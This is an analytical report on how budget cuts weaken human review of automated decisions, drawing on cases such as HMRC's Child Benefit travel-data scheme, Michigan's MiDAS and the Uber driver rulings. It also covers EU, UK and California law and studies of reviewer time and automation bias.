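# Protecting Meaningful Human Review of Automated Decisions from Budget Cuts in Government and Industry

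## What human review is for and why it is easily cut

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines a decision about someone, either before it takes effect or after the affected person objects. An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely determines, by fixed rules or a statistical model. A date check that stops a pension counts, even if it involves no artificial intelligence. A deployer is an agency or company that uses such software to decide about people. Benefit agencies, tax offices, insurers and lenders are all deployers now, and data protection and AI laws require many of them to keep a person involved. Deployers can stop paying for these reviewers when they need to save money.

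Child Benefit, a regular payment to people raising children in the UK, shows how such a decision comes about. Generally only UK residents can claim it, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the steps. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them against passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, immediately suspended the payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence.

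Passenger records show who meant to travel, but not whether they did. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother lost her benefit over a flight she never checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis. Another mother, in The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return because there are no UK passport checks on the Irish land border.

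Health insurance is an example from private industry. When a clinic bills a patient's insurer, the insurer's software can check the bill against the membership list and the plan's exclusions, then pay or deny it. A misspelled name can be enough to cause a denial. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research group KFF, covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Insurers there received 451 million claims in 2024 from doctors and hospitals in their own networks and denied about 85 million, or 19%. A quarter of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate, a late filing or missing information. Only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. These figures do not separate denials by software from denials by staff, though the administrative ones are the kind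 that a fixed rule can easily decide.

### Three places for a person

Some automated systems advise a person, who makes the decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, gave its officers a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and left the choice between custody and rehabilitation to the officer. Officers frequently followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. The EDPS advises treating a system as fully automated when staff rely that heavily on its recommendations.

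A person can instead approve the result before it takes effect. When HMRC piloted its travel-data scheme in 2024, experienced compliance staff first looked up each matched claimant in the payroll tax records. Evidence of a continuing UK job suggested that the claimant had never left, so HMRC opened no enquiry and kept paying. This check removed 12% of the matches before any claimant lost money.

A person can also review a decision after someone objects to it. A Child Benefit claimant can ask HMRC to reconsider, or can appeal. A patient can appeal to the insurer and then, for some kinds of claim, to an independent reviewer. Review by the deployer's own staff is internal, and review by an outside body such as a tribunal is external. A reviewer who replaces the system's result with a different one overrides it.

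The timing of human review determines who bears the loss while a case is being checked. In its full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC kept the payroll check but moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had already stopped. It did so because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. This was a staffing gap more than a budget cut, since the Treasury had granted extra money to recruit. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases investigated in the rollout were ineligible, against 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the two stages are hard to compare. Even so, 59% of the rollout cases ended with HMRC confirming the claimant as eligible or dropping the case on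 payroll evidence. In a September letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, HMRC (2026) agreed that it had made errors and said it intended to implement all of the auditors' recommendations.

### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in automated decisions seldom say why. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible purposes, a few of which have little to do with better decisions, such as slowing the process down or preserving a job. For someone who has lost a benefit or an insurance payment, the most important purpose is correcting wrong decisions.

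MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud, is a cautionary example. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor and, if they did not reply, began to take their tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The error rate with reviewers was still very high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is hard to dismiss. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

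Rechecking the data cannot fix an error caused by a fact that was never in it, such as the hospital bed or the bus or car home from Dublin. A reviewer who only reruns the match will get the same wrong answer, so someone has to ask the claimant. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that if the legal standard is "medical necessity", the factors in the software cannot be the only way to prove it, and a person with a right to contest the decision must be able to present other relevant factors to the reviewer.

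The classic American statement of the right to be heard, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), predates all of these systems. New York City residents had challenged the way officials ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with the recipient and then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person, and got a proper hearing only after the payments had stopped.

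*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a Michigan Law Review comment on the same litigation, describes what this meant for one family. Officials cut off benefits to a mother of four on a landlady's mistaken tip that the woman's husband visited every night. She waited four months for the hearing she requested. During that time, her landlord evicted the family for unpaid rent, and the children lost weight and fell ill.

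In Goldberg v. Kelly, the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare benefits. Welfare recipients have no other resources, so a wrongful cut leaves them without the means to live during the dispute and takes away much of their ability to fight it. The state must give timely notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though it need not supply one. The person deciding must be impartial and must have had no part in the original determination. The hearing can be less formal than a trial. The ruling rests on the Due Process Clause, which restrains only governments, so it doesn't entitle anyone to a hearing against a private insurer. The Court later narrowed the ruling's reach in Mathews v. Eldridge.

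*Goldberg* also shows how review makes someone answerable for a decision. The decision maker has to state reasons and point to the evidence, so the claimant can challenge those reasons and hold a named official to them. Landau and colleagues observe that individual challenges can also uncover systemic errors, so one person's appeal may help thousands who never filed one. But a reviewer without real power over the outcome can easily be blamed for the system's failures. Crootof and colleagues collect cases, from the Boeing 737 Max to an American destroyer, in which investigators or manufacturers blamed the human operators for what was largely a failure of design.

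### Who saves and who pays

In *Goldberg*, New York's officials made a financial argument that still holds up. They said that stopping payments at once protects public funds, and that holding hearings only on request after termination means far fewer hearings, since most people accept a termination without challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that hearings before termination would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited. But it held that the recipient's interest outweighed these costs. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, as well as procedural expenses it could not have foreseen.

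The Court was weighing costs to everyone, but a budget holder sees only some of them. In an invented example, a review team costs £1 million a year and the software makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year. The team finds and corrects half of them, which is its catch rate. Each uncorrected error costs £400, shared among the person affected, the courts and other public services, so the team prevents £2 million of loss a year, twice what it costs. But the deployer would bear only a twentieth of that loss, or £100,000, as compensation or legal fees. Closing the team would therefore appear to save the deployer £900,000 a year, but would leave society as a whole £1 million worse off.

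A wrongly stopped benefit appears in the deployer's accounts as money saved unless the claimant comes back for it. Under the process HMRC designed, a claimant who did not reply lost the benefit. In the 2025 rollout, the letter to people who had travelled to much of Europe ran to 14 pages, with over 70 standard questions. HMRC cannot tell from a missing reply whether a family has moved to Spain or is still in Leeds and gave up on the form.

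The accounts of that rollout cover the savings more fully than the harm to claimants. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The rollout also created extra work for HMRC, which handled over 22,500 calls from claimants. The weeks claimants spent without income were not recorded anywhere, and HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment.

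Sometimes the agency itself pays for cutting human review, but later and under another budget heading. By then, the manager who recorded the original saving may well have left. Arkansas used to send nurses to the homes of disabled residents to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 it replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, hoping to save money, and ended up in court, where officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) see a pattern in which agencies spent millions on automated systems and then millions more to repair the damage.

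The loss stays hidden for so long because few people appeal. HealthCare.gov customers appealed about 263,000 of their 85 million denied in-network claims, roughly three in a thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and overturned the rest. We can't assume the same rate for the other 84.7 million, since people presumably appeal when they have a good case, and many denials are plain duplicates. But the small number of appeals isn't evidence that the other denials were right. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Landau and colleagues describe further obstacles for poorer people: they can't afford a lawyer, legal aid is overstretched, the paperwork is confusing, and appealing takes time away from work or from caring for someone.

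Deployers tend to assume that people who don't object accept the decisions. New York's officials did so in 1969, and HMRC pointed out to its auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. The Child Benefit errors came to light within about two months, probably because thousands of families lost a regular payment at about the same time and some of them went to the press. Scattered refusals of individual medical bills don't attract this kind of attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts for years before the government abandoned it.

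### The case for automation

Human deciders are fallible too. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that an agency should compare a tool with the people who do the job now, who tire, forget and favour what they already believe. In the United States, the outcomes of social security disability claims vary markedly depending on which official handles them. They also cite one line of research on bail projecting that an algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime, though bail is a prediction problem in a way that many benefit claims are not. Coglianese and Lai think a shared algorithm may be easier to correct than a large workforce is to retrain. This seems right once somebody has noticed the error, but until then the algorithm repeats it in every similar case.

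Slow human review also causes harm. The New York mother lost her home while waiting for a hearing. State rules required one within ten working days of a request, but the officials' side conceded in the Supreme Court that nobody kept to the time limits. Even a careful hearing would not have saved her tenancy if she had to wait four months for it.

Public money is also at stake. HMRC estimated fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million in 2024-25, about 2% of spending. The alternative it considered to matching data was to make all claimants reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would have meant extra work for nearly seven million families. The auditors wanted HMRC to keep innovating. Hiring more reviewers is also not always the best use of additional money. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that human oversight is not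 a "silver bullet" and that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until its designers have fixed it.

HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, restoring the payroll check as the first step and giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. It opened at most 50 new cases a week at first, raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April, and planned further increases. The previous autumn, it had opened 23,794 enquiries in about three months, which would take more than four and a half years at 100 a week.

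## When human review counts as meaningful

A deployer that cuts its review team may well keep some form of review, so anyone judging the cut needs a standard for what remains. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, competence, time and independence to change the outcome. Review that formally exists but almost never changes the outcome, or almost never could, is nominal. Legislators and regulators in the EU, the UK and California each name some of these conditions, but they are far more specific about authority and training than about the staff time that review requires.

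### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them, such as the loss of a benefit, or a similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of online credit. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a deployer may still leave the decision to software when a contract makes this necessary, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents.

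Under Article 22, a deployer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies will more often rely on a law that authorises the decision, and Article 22 only requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. A benefit claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on the wording of the national law.

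Human review before a decision takes effect can remove the decision from Article 22, because software no longer makes it alone. This gives deployers a reason to put an employee's name on decisions that software has in effect made. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU privacy regulators, tried to prevent this in guidelines it adopted in 2017. Under its reading, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply a score without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria do not cover the reviewer's time or independence.

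The leading case on the word "solely" is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that supplied a loan applicant's poor score to a lender. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though it was the lender that turned down the applicant. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders refused almost every applicant with a poor score.

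Under the CJEU's ruling, a loan officer's signature on every refusal does not by itself keep a credit score outside Article 22 if the signature nearly always follows the score. If a bank halves its team of loan officers and the rest stop looking beyond the score, the bank relies on the score more strongly, and its cuts could bring the credit agency under Article 22. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

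In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which deployers may decide by software alone. Deployers could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. Lenders and employers would then have less reason to pay for review before a decision and would rely more on review after someone objects, which few people do. The original wording still applied when Rijo described it in October 2026.

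### The UK's undefined word

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Deployers may now let software alone make significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Deployers must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

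The Act put the word "meaningful" into the UK GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article doesn't define the phrase and only requires deployers to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal traits. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular kinds of case count as meaningful involvement. A government short of money could use that power to declare a minimal check sufficient without passing a new Act.

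For now the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), has five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
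- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human review of every decision about a person. Spot checks don't count, because the decisions nobody samples get no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. It does count when an HR manager looks through the clocking-in records before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness. The ICO writes that deployers "must" make involvement active rather than token, but that reviewers "should" meet the five criteria, which leaves some room to argue about each criterion.

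The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) applies nearly the same criteria to review after an objection. The reviewer also needs access to the original facts and must weigh any new evidence from the person affected. The deployer has one month to act on a request for review, with up to two more months if the request is complex.

In comments on the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, the American privacy group EPIC complained that the guidance's scope was too narrow, because a person could press a button while the software made every decision that mattered. The ICO answers that pressing a button isn't meaningful involvement, so the safeguards still apply. This works in principle, but deployers first classify their own processes, and a deployer that wrongly believes its reviewers are doing their job will not tell people that they have a right to human intervention.

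The ICO's draft also leaves a gap for simple software. When software automatically applies a rule that a human set, the ICO doesn't regard the result as a decision by the system. Its example is a shop's software rejecting a type of payment card. A benefits agency might argue that a rule flagging everyone who has been abroad for 12 weeks works in the same way. That argument looks weak if the rule leads to a suspended benefit, since the ICO lists refusal of a benefit as a legal effect, but the draft doesn't settle it.

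The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In its August briefing, *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer and a statutory code in 2027. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Courts will have to take the statutory code into account.

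### Rules that have yet to apply

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about the reviewers themselves. Article 14 requires developers to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

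Article 26(2) comes closest to addressing staffing with the word "support", which a court could read to include enough hours for the caseload. However, a finance director defending a cut would surely cite Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the developer specifies.

High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, such as a simple date check. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agency that dismisses its reviewers in December 2026 would therefore not breach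 Article 26, though it may still breach the GDPR.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect sooner. The state's privacy agency finalised them in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business's technology counts as a replacement unless a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Unlike Article 22A, the regulations define human involvement in the legal text itself.

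A Californian business must generally let consumers opt out of such technology. One alternative is to let them appeal to a reviewer who meets much the same test, so a business that relies on this exemption must keep competent reviewers. But the regulations don't apply to state agencies, and they don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case or how many reviewers a business needs.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

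In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a case involving Uber, which did have human reviewers. *Uber judgment*, a case note by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had told four drivers it was closing their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions.

Uber replied that its fraud software, which applied dozens of rules, was only the first step, and that two members of its operational risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to look at other facts and circumstances before confirming fraud. The process Uber described is close to what the ICO now asks for.

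The court rejected the argument for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. A lower court had accepted the reviews, but this court concluded that they were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had two reviewers per case and a sensible protocol, but it could not show that either had made any difference.

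For the remaining driver, it was undisputed that Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. This is a fairly generous standard, since an interviewer can hear the driver out and still simply confirm what the software found. But it suggests that Uber could have strengthened its position on the other drivers with a record of what each reviewer looked up, how the driver replied and why the reviewer rejected the reply, and perhaps with cases in which the team had cleared drivers flagged by the software. The court did not list these items, but each addresses something it found missing.

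Interviews take far longer than confirming an alert on a screen, so they are an obvious cut when a team shrinks. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that by dropping them, a company may lose its best evidence that anyone reviewed the case.

In a later case, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's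 October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

### How a cut defeats each condition

All of these tests include the reviewer's authority, which a budget cut can remove without changing anyone's job description. Suppose an agency lets junior staff confirm the software's result but requires a senior official to approve every override. If the agency then leaves half of the senior posts vacant, overrides wait in a queue while confirmations go through at once. Junior staff will soon learn that confirming the result is the faster way to finish a case. A reviewer's authority should therefore include the power to override a result without waiting for someone else's approval.

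A reviewer needs more information than the system's output. The Working Party, the ICO and California expect the reviewer to consider other relevant material, whereas Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concentrate on understanding the system. A reviewer also needs to know how the software reached its result. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that deployers must explain to the person affected the procedure and principles they actually applied, and a deployer that can produce that explanation can also give it to its own staff. Budget cuts tend to remove the sources of information that require labour, such as phone lines, interviews and home visits. The reviewer then has only the data the software already had, and so repeats its mistakes.

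Competence declines when a deployer replaces experienced staff with cheaper staff. HMRC, for example, did not trust its temporary staff with the payroll check. The legal language on competence is fairly strong. The ICO wants trained and qualified reviewers, Article 26(2) requires training, and California's reviewer must know how to use the output. Training records and job grades make a decline in competence relatively easy to document. But none of these rules specifies a qualification or a number of training hours, so a deployer could satisfy a careless auditor with a short online course.

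None of the tests sets a minimum review time per case. In a way, the deadlines for replying to an objection make this worse, because they limit how long a person waits but don't guarantee any minimum time for the review. Suppose that 20 reviewers handle 400 cases in a seven-hour day, which gives each case 21 minutes. If the deployer dismisses 15 of the reviewers and the caseload stays the same, each case gets just over five minutes. The remaining reviewers keep the same powers, files and certificates. The time needed for a sound review is an empirical question and varies with the type of decision, but the deployer ought to have to explain a fourfold drop.

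The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment tools, shows how a shortage of time can weaken human review. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO found that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and was trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

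The ICO classifies the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. So candidates for the same job can receive meaningful review or none, depending on their score. This manager had authority, information and at least some training, but seems mainly to have lacked the time to use them. An employer could end up in the same position by cutting its hiring team, even if its written procedures stayed the same, and would then owe every rejected candidate the safeguards in Article 22C.

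Independence gets the least attention. *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires an impartial decision maker, but it binds only American governments. In a 2019 blog post, the ICO wrote that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system (excerpted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The five criteria in the ICO's 2026 draft don't repeat this.

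A budget cut can damage reviewers' independence by merging the team that makes decisions with the team that reviews them, so that people check their own work or a close colleague's. It can also make reviewers afraid to disagree with the software, especially if they are on temporary contracts, have targets for cases closed, and expect another round of redundancies. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, is unusual in requiring both enough staff and protection for reviewers who override automated decisions.

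### A checklist for judging a cut

The questions below apply to any deployer that has reduced its review staff. "Named" means the law or the regulator's guidance states the condition, "vague" means its wording could arguably include the condition, and "silent" means it contains no such requirement. The UK column uses the ICO's draft criteria, and the AI Act column covers duties that do not yet apply.

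| Question after the cut | GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | UK Act and ICO draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer change the result without waiting for someone else? (authority) | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Does the reviewer see facts beyond the system's output, including the person's own evidence? (information) | Named | Named | Vague: covers understanding the output | Named |
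| Does the reviewer understand the system and the subject? (competence) | Named, without a standard | Named, without a standard | Named, without a standard | Named for interpreting the output |
| Does each case get enough minutes? (time) | Silent | Silent | Vague: "necessary support" | Silent |
| Are there enough reviewers for the caseload? (staffing) | Silent | Silent | Vague: deployers may organise their own resources | Silent |
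| Can the reviewer disagree with the system without being punished, and did someone else make the first decision? (independence) | Silent | Silent in the 2026 draft criteria | Silent | Silent |

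## How much time and how many reviewers it takes

The GDPR, the UK's new articles and California's regulations set no minimum time for a review, so evidence on how far a review team can shrink has to come from reviewers who lost time. The best evidence comes from American patent examiners and an immigration appeals board. Neither group was checking decisions made by software, so their experience is a limited guide for a benefits agency or an insurer. Experiments on people who work with software are more relevant, but few of them vary the workload.

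### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and different enough from what already exists to deserve a patent. The US Patent Office allots examiners a set number of hours per application, with more for complex technologies and fewer for senior examiners. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10 to 15%. For an artificial intelligence application, an examiner at the junior pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

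Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the same examiners with different amounts of time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Because they compared each examiner with his or her own earlier record, the promotion of lenient examiners can't by itself explain the results. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so senior examiners weren't just receiving applications for better inventions.

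Grant rates, which averaged 68%, rose with every promotion. An examiner's grant rate was 3.8 percentage points higher at GS-9 than it had been at GS-7, and 18.6 points higher by GS-14. The GS-14 difference was still 10.3 points after Frakes and Wasserman allowed for years of experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected an idea as obvious, a rejection that takes especially long to argue. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. The European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to approve the same inventions.

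The errors went in one direction because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless he or she can state a reason to refuse it, so an unfinished search ends in a grant. In automated decisions, the software's result is usually the one that stands if the reviewer does no further work. By the same logic, a hurried reviewer of benefit suspensions would let more wrongful ones stand.

This is an inference, and the two jobs differ in important ways. Patent examiners make the original decision without a recommendation in front of them, and they have hours where a benefits reviewer may have minutes. The most senior promotions also free examiners from needing a colleague's second signature, which could make them more lenient for reasons unrelated to time, although grant rates rose at the lower promotions too. The patent figures support the claim that less time means less scrutiny, but they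 don't show what would happen if an agency cut review time from 45 minutes to 30.

### An appeals board that doubled its output

The US Board of Immigration Appeals mostly hears appeals from people whom an immigration judge has ordered to leave the country. Like reviewers of automated decisions, its members check decisions they did not make. In 2000 more than 58,000 appeals were waiting. *Written Testimony of Stephen H. Legomsky* (2008), a law professor's evidence to Congress, describes how Attorney General John Ashcroft tried to clear the backlog in 2002. He assigned most appeals to a single member instead of three, and allowed that member to affirm the judge's decision without giving reasons. He also cut the Board from 23 positions to 11.

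The Board did get faster. GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that the Board decided about 12,000 asylum appeals in the 2001 fiscal year and 22,000 to 23,000 in each of the next three. But it ruled in favour of asylum seekers less often, in 21% of decisions in the four and a half years before the change and 10% in the four and a half years after. The drop came quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, the Board rejected 86% of its appeals in October 2002, compared with 59% a year earlier.

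Legomsky's explanation is similar to the one Frakes and Wasserman give for the patents. A member who wanted to reverse a judge had to take the time to write an opinion with defensible reasons, but could affirm without writing anything. Members with enormous caseloads therefore had a good reason to affirm.

The members who lost their seats were the ones who had voted most often for noncitizens. In the months when members knew that some of them would be removed but not which ones, some also began to rule for noncitizens far less often. So part of the fall may reflect fear of removal or the change in membership, rather than the change in time. Legomsky concedes that cause and effect are hard to prove. The Justice Department maintained that each appeal got the time it needed and that the quality of review hadn't changed.

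The success rate was already falling before the change, from 29% in 1998 to 16% in 2001. The Board decided about twice as many appeals after the change, so by GAO's figures it ruled for asylum seekers roughly 2,000 times a year both before and after. Perhaps the backlog was full of weak appeals, or perhaps a board can write only so many reversals a year and affirms the rest. GAO had no data on the merits of the cases, so its figures can't show whether either explanation is right.

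GAO found that from 2004 to 2006, single members ruled for the asylum seeker in 7% of their decisions and three-member panels did so in 52%. The gap is weak evidence for using panels, because a member who wanted to reverse the judge could send the case to a panel for that reason. Panels therefore received the stronger appeals.

### Experiments on people who work with software

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested automation bias under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, the experts had ten seconds per image.

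Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had correctly placed the sample above or below a medically important threshold switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions led experts to fix a wrong answer only 29 times.

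There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had to hurry. Nineteen cases are very few to average, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation. Judging a picture in ten seconds is also a poor model of reviewing benefit files for a year.

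Effort seems to matter as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on annotations with an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. The appeals board had much the same problem with its written opinions. A deployer can reduce this problem without hiring anyone by requiring no more forms or signatures for an override than for a confirmation.

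Reviewers can become careless when the software is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another study it covers, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. A staffing plan should therefore use the share of the software's errors that reviewers catch. Their overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because most of the time they only have to agree with a correct result.

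### Can reviewers do the job at all?

Hiring more reviewers is a waste if people miss most of the software's errors even with plenty of time. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, comes close to saying so. Green read 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they assume, with little evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In most of the studies Green reviews, people are bad at telling when to follow an algorithm. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions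 to double-check.

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. A legislature that worries about an inaccurate algorithm adds a person to the process and feels reassured. The agency then adopts the algorithm, and when it fails, a caseworker who had little control over it gets the blame. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed its use in sentencing because a judge would keep discretion. Green argues that the court should have barred the score until it improved. Likewise, if an agency expects to override an algorithm often, it should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

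Green would replace a general duty to add a human with a requirement that each agency justify its algorithm in writing and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green explicitly rejects leaving governments to depend on the algorithm alone, so a finance director who quoted Green in support of dismissing reviewers would be misusing the argument. An agency that believes its reviewers are useless should show that the software is good enough without them or stop using it.

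Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give Green some support. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same team, the gap is 0.35. The combination still did 0.53 better than people working without AI, but a deployer considering removing its reviewers needs to know how they compare with the software alone.

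Whether combining people with AI improves decisions depends on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, in the 2024 data, combinations gained 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. A deployer whose software is better than its staff might therefore make fewer errors without them, but it would need good evidence that the software is better. Removing people without that evidence is risky, since the fraud findings of Michigan's MiDAS system were wrong far more often when no person took part.

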